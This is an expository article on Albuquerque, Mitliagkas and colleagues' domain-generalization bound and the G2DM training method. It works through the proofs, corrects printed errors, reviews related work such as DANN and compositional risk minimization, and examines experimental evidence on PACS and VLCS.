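# Ioannis Mitliagkas on domain generalization via distribution matching

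## The problem of unseen domains and the origin of the paper

Domain generalization is the problem of learning, from several sources of labelled data, a predictor that also works on a source not seen in training. In *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, Albuquerque, Monteiro, Darvishi and colleagues (2019) asked when this can succeed. They proved an upper bound on a classifier's error on an unseen source and used it to derive a training method, G2DM, which makes the training sources hard to tell apart.

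One of their motivating cases is speech recognition. A company trains a speech recognizer on recordings of a limited number of people, and after release nearly everyone who uses it has a voice that is not in the recordings. The company cannot retrain the system for every new speaker, so it must use the recordings it already has to prepare the system for new voices. Albuquerque's doctoral thesis, *On Robust and Generative Neural Networks with Applications to Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2021), which includes the same work as a chapter, adds the medical case of a program that outlines tumours in scans, which nobody can retrain for each new patient.

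### What each setting allows in training

Most theory of supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, assumes that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The training set then works much like the sample in an opinion poll. If it is large enough relative to the predictor's flexibility, accuracy on the training set is a fair guide to accuracy on new examples.

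Albuquerque objects that nobody can verify the i.i.d. assumption, because nobody has access to the distribution itself, and that it leaves out changes of conditions that are common in practice. Suppose most dog photographs in a training set happen to contain a bone-shaped toy. A neural network may learn to detect the toy and ignore the shape of the ears. Test photographs from the same collection would mostly contain the toy too, so the network would pass an i.i.d. test but fail on photographs of dogs from elsewhere.

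Domain adaptation relaxes part of the assumption. The training data come from one distribution, the source, and the test data from another, the target. The learner has labelled examples from the source and, in the usual version, unlabelled examples from the target. For the speech recognizer, the target examples would be untranscribed recordings of the new speaker, available before training ends. These are easier to obtain than transcribed speech, but the recognizer would still need another training run for each new speaker.

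In domain generalization, the learner has labelled examples from several source domains but no data, labelled or unlabelled, from the new domains where the predictor may be tested. The predictor should do well on both the sources and the new domains. Variety among the sources can help make up for the missing data. With ten speakers in the training set, for example, it is at least possible to find out which features of the sound change from speaker to speaker and which stay the same for a given word.

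The same difficulty affects brain-computer interfaces, the thesis's other main subject. These systems read electroencephalography (EEG) signals, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up on the scalp, and responses to the same stimulus differ from person to person. The standard remedy is calibration, in which an operator collects labelled recordings from each new user and retrains the model on them. This is slow and can be too expensive. A working method for domain generalization would make calibration unnecessary.

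### Domains, risk and covariate shift

Mitliagkas and his co-authors define a domain as a pair consisting of a probability distribution D over inputs, such as sound clips or photographs, and a labelling rule f that assigns the correct label to each input. The rule is deterministic, so each input has one correct label within a domain. (If the same input could have different labels, D would have to cover pairs of inputs and labels.) Source domains are those for which the learner has labelled examples, and unseen domains are those the predictor encounters only at test time.

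A predictor h also maps inputs to labels, and its risk on a domain is its expected error there:

R(h) = average, over inputs x from D, of L(h(x), f(x))

The loss L measures how far the prediction h(x) is from the correct label f(x). If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate.

Computing the risk exactly would require the whole distribution, so the usual approach is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the predictor with the smallest average loss on n examples. With several source domains, plain ERM pools all their examples and ignores which domain each one came from. A domain generalization method has to beat this baseline, and it is not obvious that it will, because pooling already exposes the predictor to some of the variety among the sources.

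Two domains can differ in their input distributions, their labelling rules, or both. Covariate shift is the assumption that only the input distribution changes. It is plausible for photographs and drawings of animals, where a horse should be labelled "horse" in either style. It is much less safe for EEG, where similar signals from two people may correspond to different mental states.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If an unseen domain could have any labelling rule, that rule could reverse every label in the sources, and a predictor that was perfect on the sources would be wrong on every example from the unseen domain.

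### Measuring the distance between two domains

To say anything about error on a new domain, one needs a measure of how far its inputs are from the old ones. The authors use the H-divergence. Let H be a set of classifiers that answer 0 or 1. For a classifier η in H, let S(η) be the share of inputs from domain S to which η gives the answer 1, and let T(η) be the same share for domain T. Then

d_H(S, T) = 2 × sup |S(η) − T(η)|

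where the supremum ("sup", in effect the largest value) runs over all classifiers η in H. The divergence is 0 when every classifier in H gives the answer 1 equally often in the two domains, and it reaches its maximum of 2 when some classifier answers 1 on all of one domain and on none of the other.

The measure depends on H by design. If H contains only classifiers that respond to loudness, two speakers who talk equally loudly have a divergence of 0, even if one has a high voice and the other a low one. A larger H that also includes classifiers that respond to pitch would distinguish them. The measure ignores differences that no classifier in H can detect, which is reasonable if the predictors of interest cannot detect them either.

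It also makes the divergence something one can estimate, by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. Say that the classifier should answer 1 for inputs from S and 0 for inputs from T. Its error rate on S is then 1 − S(η), and its error rate on T is T(η). The two error rates add up to

1 − (S(η) − T(η))

so the classifier with the smallest total error is also the one with the largest gap between the shares. (The absolute value makes no difference as long as H also contains the reverse of each classifier, the one that swaps 0 and 1.) The estimate of the divergence is therefore 2 × (1 − total error).

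If a classifier answers 1 on 90% of the inputs from S and 20% of those from T, the gap is 0.7, which gives a divergence of 1.4. Its error rates, 10% on S and 20% on T, add up to 0.3, and 2 × (1 − 0.3) gives the same 1.4. A classifier no better than a coin toss has a total error of 1, which gives a divergence of 0.

This calculation requires only the domain of each example, not its task label. It also requires the best classifier in H, which training a neural network may well fail to find. A weak classifier makes two domains look closer than they are, but a very flexible one can memorize small samples and find a difference between two batches from the same domain. The guarantees for estimates from finite samples therefore require H to have limited complexity.

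### The bound for a known target

The result that the authors set out to extend comes from domain adaptation. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked under what conditions a classifier that learned from source data will perform well on a target with a different distribution. Write R(h, S) for the risk of predictor h on the source and R(h, T) for its risk on the target. In the form that Albuquerque gives, their bound is

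R(h, T) ≤ R(h, S) + d(S, T) + λ

and it holds for every h in the set H of candidate predictors. The divergence d(S, T) here uses a set of classifiers built from H, usually written H∆H. Each classifier in this second set takes two predictors from H and answers 1 on exactly those inputs where the two disagree. The last term, λ, is the smallest total of source risk and target risk that any single predictor in H can achieve.

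The argument behind the bound is short when the risk is an error rate and there are two labels. Let h* be the predictor that achieves the total λ.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. So the risk of h there is at most the target risk of h* plus the share of target inputs on which the two disagree.
2. The share of disagreement on the target can exceed the share on the source by at most the largest gap that a classifier in H∆H can show between the domains.
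3. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The share of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source risks.

Adding these up gives the source risk of h, the gap between the domains, and the two risks of h*, which sum to λ. The definition of the divergence contains a factor of 2, so the gap is only half of d(S, T), and the bound above is looser than necessary.

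A learner can measure the first term from labelled source data and the second from unlabelled examples of both domains, but it needs target labels to measure the third, λ. If the labelling rules conflict, so that no predictor in H does well on both domains, λ is large and the bound is uninformative, however similar the inputs look. Under covariate shift, the domains share a labelling rule, and if that rule is in H, λ is 0 because the rule makes no errors on either domain.

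The bound also limits the target error only from above, so large terms do not prove that the error is large. When two domains are easy to tell apart, d(S, T) is close to 2 and the right-hand side exceeds 1, which gives no information because an error rate is never more than 1 anyway. A predictor may still perform well on the target domain, because it need not use the features that distinguish the two domains.

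An obvious way to use the bound is to change the representation of the inputs until the two domains look alike. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), an earlier method for domain adaptation, do this with an encoder that turns inputs into features, a classifier that predicts task labels from the features, and a discriminator that predicts from the same features whether an example came from the source or the target domain. Training adjusts the discriminator to reduce its error and the encoder to increase that error. It also adjusts the encoder and classifier to keep the error on source labels low. Otherwise the encoder could map every input to the same point, which would make the domains indistinguishable but the features useless for the task.

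DANN needs unlabelled target examples for its discriminator to compare with the source, and the resulting encoder suits that one target. The bound has the same limitation, because no one can estimate d(S, T) without examples from T. Albuquerque and colleagues instead measure the divergences among the sources and assume that the unseen domain lies close to some mixture of them.

### Authors and versions

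The final version has five authors: Isabela Albuquerque, João Monteiro, Mohammad Darvishi, Tiago H. Falk and Ioannis Mitliagkas. Albuquerque was a doctoral student under Falk at the Institut national de la recherche scientifique (INRS), part of the Université du Québec. Monteiro also worked at INRS. Mitliagkas, the last author, was at Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute, and the Université de Montréal. His Mila profile lists his current posts as associate professor at the university and part-time research scientist at Google DeepMind. The bound and the method are joint work by all five.

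Four of the five had already published together. The *BibTeX records* of dblp, a computer science bibliography, list a June 2019 paper on generative adversarial networks by Albuquerque, Monteiro, Falk, Mitliagkas and two others. In these networks, a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator classifies data as real or artificial; the 2019 paper used many discriminators at once. That October, Albuquerque, Monteiro, Falk and others presented a way to estimate how much EEG data shift from person to person. The work on unseen domains draws on both. Its training method uses several discriminators, and its test cases include EEG data.

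The preprint first appeared on 3 November 2019 as "Adversarial target-invariant representation learning for domain generalization", without Darvishi among the authors. The fourth version, of 15 June 2020, has the present title. The sixth and last, of 15 September 2021, includes a notice that the authors had submitted the work to the IEEE. According to Albuquerque's thesis, the authors presented the paper in July 2020 at a workshop on uncertainty and robustness at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and in September 2021 it was under review at *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics: Systems*.

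It seems that no journal version followed. As of April 2024, dblp listed the work only as a preprint, still under its first title. The same list does include journal articles from those years, among them another paper by Albuquerque, on EEG and mental workload. The thesis also describes that paper as under review at an IEEE journal, and it came out in a different journal in 2022. DomainBed, a later test suite for domain generalization, quoted the preprint's published score on one benchmark as the best earlier result, but without running the method.

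## The bound on error in unseen domains

Albuquerque and colleagues' guarantee depends on how close the unseen domain is to a mixture of the sources. Sampling from a mixture means picking a source at random, with fixed probabilities, and then drawing an input from it. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the sources.

If the training data are recordings of ten speakers, the hull contains only mixtures of those ten voices, in any proportions. It excludes an eleventh speaker and even a voice halfway between two of the ten, because a mixture of two speakers consists of some clips from one and some from the other. New users of a speech recognizer will therefore almost always fall outside the hull, so the important quantity is their distance from it, as measured by the classifiers in H.

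### The distance between two mixtures

Let ε be the largest H-divergence between any two sources. Lemma 1 states that the divergence between any two mixtures of the sources is also at most ε.

The proof starts with two mixtures, one with weights a₁, a₂, … and another with weights b₁, b₂, …. For any classifier η in H, let sᵢ be the share of source i on which η outputs 1.

1. On the first mixture, η answers 1 on a share Σ aᵢsᵢ of the inputs. On the second, the share is Σ bⱼsⱼ.
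2. The weights of each mixture sum to 1, so the difference between the two shares equals Σ aᵢbⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ), where the sum runs over all pairs i and j.
3. No gap sᵢ − sⱼ is larger than ε/2 in size, because the divergence is twice the largest gap.
4. The products aᵢbⱼ are non-negative and also sum to 1. The difference in step 2 is therefore an average of gaps, and it cannot exceed the largest of them, which is at most ε/2.
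5. The same holds for every η in H, so the divergence between the mixtures is at most ε.

Suppose H contains a single classifier, which puts 20%, 50% and 60% of the inputs from three sources in class 1. The largest gap is 0.4, so ε is 0.8. The classifier puts 35% of an equal mixture of the first two sources in class 1, and 55% of an equal mixture of the last two. The gap between the mixtures is 0.2, so their divergence is 0.4, well below ε.

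An early version of the preprint, under its first title, had a weaker limit of 2ε. Its proof compared one mixture with a source, then that source with the other mixture, and each comparison contributed at most ε. Comparing the two mixtures directly makes the intermediate source unnecessary.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Let U be the unseen domain and let M be the mixture of sources nearest to it, with weights π₁, π₂, …. The divergence between U and M is γ. Theorem 1 then bounds the risk of a predictor h on the unseen domain:

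R(h, U) ≤ Σ πᵢ R(h, Sᵢ) + γ + ε + m

The first term is the weighted average of the risks on the sources Sᵢ. The last term, m, measures label mismatch. It is the smaller of two averages of the difference between the labelling rules of U and M, one over inputs from U and the other over inputs from M.

The proof begins with a bound from domain adaptation by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Their bound resembles the one by Ben-David and colleagues, but a direct comparison of the two labelling rules takes the place of λ. Albuquerque and her co-authors apply it with M as the source and U as the target, which gives

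R(h, U) ≤ R(h, M) + γ + m

They then replace γ, the distance from U to the mixture M, with the weighted average of the distances from U to the individual sources. By the triangle inequality, the distance from U to a source is at most γ plus the distance from M to that source. A single source is a mixture with all its weight on that source, so this second distance is at most ε by Lemma 1. Each distance from U to a source is therefore at most γ + ε, and so is their weighted average.

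Two details affect how to compute these terms. The theorem defines γ with H itself, but the proof measures divergence with classifiers that mark where two predictors in H disagree by more than some threshold. Zhao and colleagues also leave the factor of 2 out of their definition of divergence. With the factor included, half of γ and half of ε would be enough, so the printed bound is valid but looser than necessary.

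Corollary 1 covers the most favourable case, in which all domains share a labelling rule and the unseen domain lies inside the hull. Then γ and m are both 0, and the risk on the unseen domain is at most the weighted source risk plus ε.

Before any test data arrive, one can estimate the risk on each source from held-out labelled examples, and ε by training classifiers to tell the sources apart. The weights π are unknown because they depend on which mixture is nearest to the unseen domain, but one can use the largest source risk in place of the weighted average, which never exceeds it. There is no such substitute for γ or m, so the theorem cannot provide a figure for the error on a new domain. It is more useful as a list of quantities that would guarantee a low error if they were all small.

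The early version with the 2ε limit also had a different risk bound, with ε/2 + λ in place of the last three terms, where λ is the risk of the best predictor in H on the mixture. That bound has no γ because it assumes the unseen domain is exactly a mixture of the sources. The final theorem also applies outside the hull, where most real cases lie.

### Whether the bound needs ε

ε is the only distance term that a learner can measure and reduce, and the training method G2DM aims to reduce it. But the bound still holds if ε is removed, which a reader can check from the definition of risk alone.

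Suppose that all domains share a labelling rule. Sampling from the mixture M means choosing source i with probability πᵢ and drawing an input from it, so the average loss on M is the weighted average of the losses on the sources:

R(h, M) = Σ πᵢ R(h, Sᵢ)

This equality has no divergence term. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of one source and 12% of another, it is wrong on 8.5% of an equal mixture of the two, however much the sources differ. In the setting of Corollary 1, the unseen risk is exactly the weighted source risk, so the ε term is unnecessary.

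The same substitution works outside the hull. Put the weighted source risk into the inequality with which the proof began, and the result is

R(h, U) ≤ Σ πᵢ R(h, Sᵢ) + γ + m

The later steps of the proof only make this bound looser. Theorem 1 is true, but it does not by itself justify making the sources harder to tell apart.

With a weighted source risk of 0.085, a γ of 0.1, an ε of 0.2 and no label mismatch, the printed bound is 0.385 and the tighter bound, which omits ε, is 0.185. If a new encoder cuts ε to 0.05 but raises γ to 0.3, with the source risk unchanged, the printed bound rises to 0.435, so the change is bad even by that measure. If γ rose only to 0.2, the printed bound would fall to 0.335, but the tighter one would rise to 0.285.

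When the sources have different labelling rules, the mixture's rule should be an average of them, with weights that vary with the input in proportion to πᵢ times the density of source i at that point. If only one source contains sketches, for example, its rule alone should determine the label of a sketch. The paper incorrectly uses the fixed weights πᵢ. With the corrected weights, and a predictor that outputs 0 or 1, the equality above still holds.

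An argument for matching the sources therefore has to account for its effect on γ. Suppose the sources differ in background, and the new domain has a background found in none of them. An encoder that discards the background lowers ε and also brings the new domain closer to the sources. The method seems to rest on the hope that what varies among the sources is also what will vary in the next domain. This may often be true, but it is an empirical assumption that is not part of the theorem. If the sources were all photographed in daylight and the new domain at night, an encoder that relied less on background and more on brightness would lower ε and raise γ.

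Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021) raised a related concern by a different argument in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*. They restated the bound with source weights that the learner may fix in advance, and replaced the hull with a larger set. One such set contains every distribution whose divergence from each source is at most ε. By Lemma 1, this set includes all mixtures of the sources and can include other distributions. In their example, one source is uniform between 0 and 2 and the other between 2 and 4. A distribution uniform between 1 and 3 is not a mixture of the two, but it belongs to the larger set.

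In this version, the ε term lets the bound cover domains that are not mixtures of the sources, but it can also make the bound much looser. In the example, the two sources do not overlap, so ε is at its maximum of 2 and the bound on the error rate is at least 1 for every unseen domain.

The larger set also shrinks as ε falls. Training that aligns the sources may thus remove the member of the set that was closest to the unseen domain, and Sicilia and colleagues describe this as a pair of competing objectives. They address it by altering some training images to make them easier for the domain discriminator to classify, which keeps the sources diverse while the encoder aligns them. Average accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points over their own version of DANN in three comparisons. These gains are small but consistent with the argument.

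### What happens when a source is missing

If γ matters, variety among the sources should matter too. Removing a source shrinks the hull, so for a fixed encoder the distance from the unseen domain to the nearest mixture cannot decrease. Albuquerque and her co-authors tested the effect on accuracy with VLCS, a benchmark of four photo collections that share five classes: bird, car, chair, dog and person. They held out each collection in turn and trained on the other three, then on each pair of those three. The table gives accuracy on the unseen collection in per cent, with the range over the three pairs.

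| Unseen collection | G2DM, three sources | G2DM, two sources | ERM, three sources | ERM, two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 71.14 | 62.39–69.89 | 73.44 | 66.14–72.16 |
| LabelMe | 67.63 | 64.37–65.87 | 60.44 | 58.32–62.11 |
| Caltech-101 | 95.52 | 81.84–96.70 | 97.88 | 84.67–98.82 |
| SUN09 | 69.37 | 57.06–69.54 | 67.92 | 59.80–69.04 |

Accuracy usually fell, by an average of about 3.9 percentage points for G2DM and 2.8 for ERM across the twelve cases. The largest drop came when Caltech-101 was the unseen domain and VOC2007 was missing from training, where both methods lost more than 13 points. In three of the twelve cases, G2DM did slightly better with two sources than with three.

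Removing a source in this test also removes data. VOC2007 has 3,376 images and Caltech-101 only 1,415. With VOC2007 as the unseen collection, G2DM lost the most accuracy without SUN09, less without LabelMe and the least without Caltech-101, which is also their order from largest to smallest. A fairer test would hold the total number of images fixed and vary only the number of collections they came from. The result could equally mean that variety helps or that more data helps. It also isn't evidence for matching in particular, since ERM lost accuracy too.

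### Matched features with conflicting labels

So far the label mismatch m has been 0 or irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues showed that an encoder can create a mismatch where there was none.

In their example the inputs are numbers. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A single rule, "answer 1 between −1/2 and 3/2", is right in both domains. An encoder that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input matches the two feature distributions perfectly, since both become uniform between 0 and 1. But label 1 now falls in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. Any answer a classifier gives at a point is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates sum to 1, and a classifier with no errors on the source misclassifies every target input.

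This does not contradict the bound, because after encoding every term has to refer to the features, and m has gone from 0 to 1. Domains can share a labelling rule on the raw inputs without sharing one after encoding. Applying Corollary 1 to learned features requires a shared rule after encoding, which covariate shift in the raw inputs does not guarantee.

Domain generalization is partly protected from this failure, unlike domain adaptation, because every source has labels. If an encoder aligned two sources in this way, so that their labels conflicted, the task classifier would make many errors on them and training would penalize the encoder. The unseen domain has no similar protection. A concurrent paper, *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), gives more examples of such failures and concludes that success often depends on assumptions about unobservable quantities.

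A more ordinary problem arises when the domains contain different shares of each class. Suppose half the pictures in one domain show horses, but only a tenth do in another. If the features match perfectly, any classifier that uses them must predict "horse" equally often in both domains, so its two error rates add up to at least 0.4. Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound of this kind. They also ran DANN on pairs of digit data sets with different class shares. Accuracy on the target rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving.

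One response is to match features separately within each class, as the earlier method CIDDG does with one domain classifier per class. Another is to reweight the examples, as Sicilia and colleagues recommend, using the approach from *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020). Both are easier among sources because the labels are known. Matching within classes can still remove useful information. If the dogs in one source are mostly puppies and those in another are mostly adults, the encoder has to remove a difference in age from the features, even though it may help to identify dogs.

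A more favourable account of matching comes from Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*. They drop the hull and assume that a common random process generates both source and test domains. Let I be the mutual information between features and domain, which measures how much the features reveal about where an example came from and is 0 when they reveal nothing. Let L* be the lowest average loss that any classifier could reach from those features. For a loss between 0 and 1 that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, such as the error rate, the probability that the test risk exceeds the average risk over all domains by t or more is at most

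√(I/2)/t + 2L*/t

Matching helps directly here, because a smaller I gives a smaller probability. The second term makes that benefit conditional, because the features must still determine the label in every domain. In Zhao and colleagues' example they do not, and L* is large.

The requirements are strict. For t = 0.1 and L* = 0.01, the second term alone is 0.2, and reducing the first to 0.1 requires an I of 0.0002 nats. For comparison, I is about 1.1 nats for three equally common domains that are perfectly distinguishable. The quantity I also covers the test domains, not just the sources. To use the sources as a stand-in for all the domains, Dong and colleagues also need to limit how much the trained model depends on any one source, which they do by matching the gradients that different sources produce in training. They conclude that neither feature matching nor gradient matching is enough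 on its own.

### New combinations of known attributes

Mitliagkas later returned to the problem with a different assumption. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024), which he co-authored, asks when a classifier can handle combinations of attributes that are missing from training. Its running example is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures labelled by type of bird and background. Training might include waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water, but no waterbirds on land.

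No mixture of the three known groups produces the fourth. The authors instead assume that each attribute contributes its own additive term to the logarithm of the density of the images. The missing group then follows from the others by arithmetic on log-densities, up to a constant:

waterbird on land = landbird on land − landbird on water + waterbird on water

The weights 1, −1 and 1 sum to 1, but a mixture would not allow the negative weight. The authors call the set of all combinations reachable in this way the discrete affine hull. They prove that their method is optimal on this set if it fits the training distribution perfectly and the group proportions at test time are known. They also prove that no guarantee is possible outside the set under their assumptions.

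This set can grow quickly. With m attributes of d values each, there are dᵐ combinations, but if d is large enough, about 2c(md + d log d) random ones are enough to reach them all with probability above 1 − 1/c. For ten attributes with ten values each and c = 10, the formula gives roughly 2,500 out of ten billion.

In practice, the method first trains a classifier to predict all the attributes together, then adjusts its scores for the missing groups. On Waterbirds, with each group left out in turn, worst-group accuracy averaged 78.7%, compared with 43.0% for ERM and 75.5% for logit correction, one of the stronger alternatives.

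Under the additive assumption, this replaces the convex hull with a larger set that includes new groups as well as every mixture of the training groups. But Mahajan and colleagues need attribute labels, and each individual attribute value must occur in training. If a new speaker combines a known accent, pitch range and microphone type, the theory might apply. But if the only label is the speaker's identity, a new speaker is a new value, which the guarantee does not cover.

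## Training an encoder to hide the source domain

G2DM trains an encoder to reduce ε, the largest divergence between any two sources, by producing features that contain as little information as possible about which source an example came from. It has the same parts as DANN, but with one domain discriminator per source, which predicts from the features whether an example came from that source.

In the image experiments, the encoder is AlexNet or ResNet-18, two standard image networks that start from pretrained weights. AlexNet produces 4,096 features per image and ResNet-18 produces 512. The task classifier is a single layer that takes these features as input.

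### One training step

PACS is a benchmark of photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches that share seven classes. If sketches are the unseen domain, the other three are the sources, and each training image has one task label and three domain labels. A cartoon of a horse has the task label "horse" and the domain labels 0, 0, 1, because only the cartoon discriminator should output 1.

1. Draw 64 images from each source and encode all 192.
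2. Update each discriminator to lower its loss on the whole batch. The cartoon discriminator should answer 1 on 64 images and 0 on the other 128.
3. Update the task classifier to lower its loss on the same features.
4. Update the encoder to lower the task loss and raise the losses of the three discriminators.

The encoder update uses the new discriminators from step 2 but the task classifier as it was before step 3. Albuquerque and colleagues write the whole procedure as a minimax game:

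min over φ, θ_C, max over θ₁, …, θ_N, of L_C − Σ L_k

Here φ denotes the encoder's parameters, θ_C the task classifier's and θ_k those of discriminator k. L_C is the task loss and L_k is the loss of discriminator k. Because of the minus sign, the discriminators maximize the expression by making their losses small, and the encoder minimizes it by making those losses large.

The printed pseudocode for these updates contains mistakes. It adds the gradient of each loss where it should subtract it, which would make the discriminators and the task classifier worse at every step. In the encoder update, it takes the gradient of the discriminator loss with respect to the discriminator's parameters instead of the encoder's, and it leaves out the sum over discriminators. With a and b as learning rates and each loss averaged over the batch, the updates should be

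θ_k ← θ_k − b ∇L_k, with the gradient taken in θ_k, for each k

θ_C ← θ_C − a ∇L_C, with the gradient taken in θ_C

φ ← φ − a ∇(α L_C − (1 − α) Σ L_k), with the gradient taken in φ

The encoder and a discriminator have different numbers of parameters, so a program that followed the printed encoder update literally could not run. The mistakes are therefore almost certainly in the write-up, not the experiments.

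The weight α balances the encoder's two aims. The best runs used 0.8 with both networks, which gives the task loss four times the weight of each discriminator's loss. But the first version of the pseudocode multiplies only the discriminators' losses by α and leaves the task loss at full weight, so 0.8 would give a ratio of only 1.25 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Both versions list 0.8 as the best value for AlexNet, so one of the two formulas probably gives the wrong weights for the reported results. The search also covered only 0.35 and 0.8, plus 0.75 in the first version, so it shows little about how sensitive the method is to α.

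### One discriminator per source

With several source domains, DANN typically has a single discriminator that chooses among all of them. It updates every part of the network at once using a gradient reversal layer, which passes the features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the discriminator's gradient on the way back to the encoder. G2DM instead updates different parts of the network in turn, and the paper reports that training was generally stable without the layer.

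Multi-source domain adaptation is closer in structure, but each of its discriminators can compare one source with the target, while G2DM can only compare the sources with each other.

The most direct way to estimate ε is to train one discriminator for every pair of sources and take the largest result. That requires N(N−1)/2 discriminators for N sources, or 45 for ten speakers. G2DM's one-versus-all scheme needs only N, because each discriminator compares one source with all the others together. With three sources, as in the main PACS and VLCS experiments, both schemes need three discriminators.

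The one-versus-all scheme also estimates a different quantity, the divergence between one source and an equal mixture of the rest. The authors describe it as an average of the divergences between that source and each of the others, but it can be smaller than the average because gaps in opposite directions cancel. Suppose H contains a single classifier, which outputs 1 on 10%, 50% and 90% of the inputs from three sources. The middle source has a divergence of 0.8 from each of the others but 0 from their mixture. Each of the outer sources has a divergence of 1.2 from the mixture of the other two, while ε is 1.6.

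The value of ε is at most 2(N−1)/N times the largest one-versus-all divergence, so it is 0 if every one-versus-all divergence is 0. For any classifier, the gap between a source and the mixture of the others is N/(N−1) times the gap between that source and the average of all N. The gap between two sources is at most the sum of their gaps from that average, which gives the bound. For three sources the factor is 4/3, and the example above reaches this limit.

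A bigger problem is that G2DM adds up the discriminators' losses, whereas ε is a maximum. Suppose the encoder merges two sources completely but leaves the third fully separate. With the best possible discriminators and ordinary cross-entropy loss, the third discriminator has a loss of 0 and the other two have 0.46 each. The encoder has then achieved about 48% of the total loss it would get by matching all three sources, but ε is still at its largest possible value, 2. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Adversarial Domain Generalization*, warn of a similar shortcut with four domains, where the encoder aligns A with B and C with D but not the two pairs with each other. Full matching would still give a higher total in G2DM, but gradient training may not reach it.

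### Keeping the discriminators useful

A discriminator that classifies every example correctly does not help the encoder much. Its loss is close to 0 and barely changes when the features change a little, so the gradient carries almost no information about how to make the domains more alike. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) have the same problem when the discriminator separates real from artificial images too easily. *Multi-objective training of Generative Adversarial Networks with multiple discriminators* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) used two stabilizers against this problem, and G2DM adopts both.

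The first is random projection, in which a fixed random matrix compresses the features before they reach a discriminator, for instance from 4,096 numbers to 1,000. Real and artificial images look more alike after compression, so the discriminator takes longer to learn to distinguish them perfectly. The 2019 paper credits the idea to Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues, in whose 2017 GAN each discriminator received a different projection of the image.

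The second stabilizer changes how the losses combine. Let l_k be the generator's loss against discriminator k, and let c be a number larger than all of these losses. Instead of the sum of the losses, the generator minimizes

−Σ log(c − l_k)

With two discriminators, (c − l₁)(c − l₂) is the area of the rectangle with opposite corners (l₁, l₂) and (c, c). With more discriminators, the product is a higher-dimensional volume, hence the name log-hypervolume. The gradient weights each loss by 1/(c − l_k), so the discriminators against which the generator is doing worst have the most influence on its updates.

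The strength of this effect depends on c, which the method resets at each step to the largest current loss times a constant called the slack. With losses of 1 and 0.5, a slack of 1.1 gives the larger loss six times the weight of the smaller one, but a slack of 2.5 gives it only a third more weight. G2DM used a slack of 2.5, at which no non-negative loss can have more than 5/3 the weight of another, so the result is similar to a plain sum.

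In principle this loss suits the theorem better than a sum does. The encoder does worst against the discriminator with the lowest loss, so a hypervolume version should give the most weight to the source that is easiest to identify, which would discourage the partial merging described above. In the GAN experiments, Albuquerque and colleagues found that the hypervolume was a good compromise on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because it produced better samples than averaging the losses and needed much less computation than multiple gradient descent, which solves a small optimization problem at every step to find a direction that lowers all the losses. Those experiments tested image generation, so they don't show whether the hypervolume helps on unseen domains.

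The evidence on the stabilizers within G2DM is mixed. Albuquerque and colleagues tried seven projection sizes and no projection, using AlexNet with sketches as the unseen domain. A size of 1,000 worked best, and training without projection did not converge. But they took the other hyperparameters from a search on this same domain, and the best combination in that search included a size of 1,000. Training without projection might have converged with different learning rates. They also remark that training was generally stable, though this run was an exception.

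On VLCS, the best AlexNet setting had a projection size of 3,500, which compresses the features only slightly. For the EEG data, the size was 602, the same as the number of features, and a square random matrix almost always preserves all the information. The best ResNet-18 setting had no projection at all. One possible reason is that ResNet-18 has only 512 features, fewer than AlexNet had after its best projection. Another is the hypervolume loss, which the supplement mentions only for ResNet-18. The two networks also had different discriminators, and no run changes only one of these things, so the contribution of either stabilizer is unclear.

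### Did the domains become more alike?

A high discriminator loss is weak evidence that the domains' distributions match, because the encoder may only have found features that this discriminator handles badly. Albuquerque and colleagues therefore trained new classifiers of a different type to tell the PACS domains apart. They encoded 500 random examples from each domain with a trained model and fitted an ensemble of 100 decision trees to each pair of domains. They measured accuracy by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set for trees fitted to the rest. With equal numbers from both domains, an average accuracy of 90% corresponds to a divergence of 1.6.

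They did this for encoders trained with ERM and with G2DM, leaving out each domain in turn as the unseen one. Most of the divergences were lower under G2DM, including many between a source and the unseen domain. The exception was when Photo was the unseen domain. With AlexNet, Photo was also the only PACS domain on which G2DM was less accurate than ERM. This fits the idea that distance to the unseen domain matters, but four domains are too few to establish it.

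The lower divergences from the unseen domain are the more interesting result because training doesn't target them directly. An encoder might lower ε but raise γ, the distance from the unseen domain to the nearest mixture of sources. Each source counts as a mixture, so γ can't exceed the smallest divergence between the unseen domain and any single source. The lower divergences address this concern because when the smallest one falls, so does the upper limit on γ.

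γ itself can still rise. Suppose again that H contains one classifier, which answers 1 on 20% of one source, 80% of another and 50% of the unseen domain. The unseen domain has a divergence of 0.6 from each source, but an equal mixture of the two matches it exactly, so γ is 0. Now let training move both sources to 60% and leave the unseen domain at 50%. Both divergences fall to 0.2, and γ rises from 0 to 0.2. To measure γ, the authors would have had to compare the unseen domain with mixtures in many proportions. They could have done this after training, since it needs no task labels.

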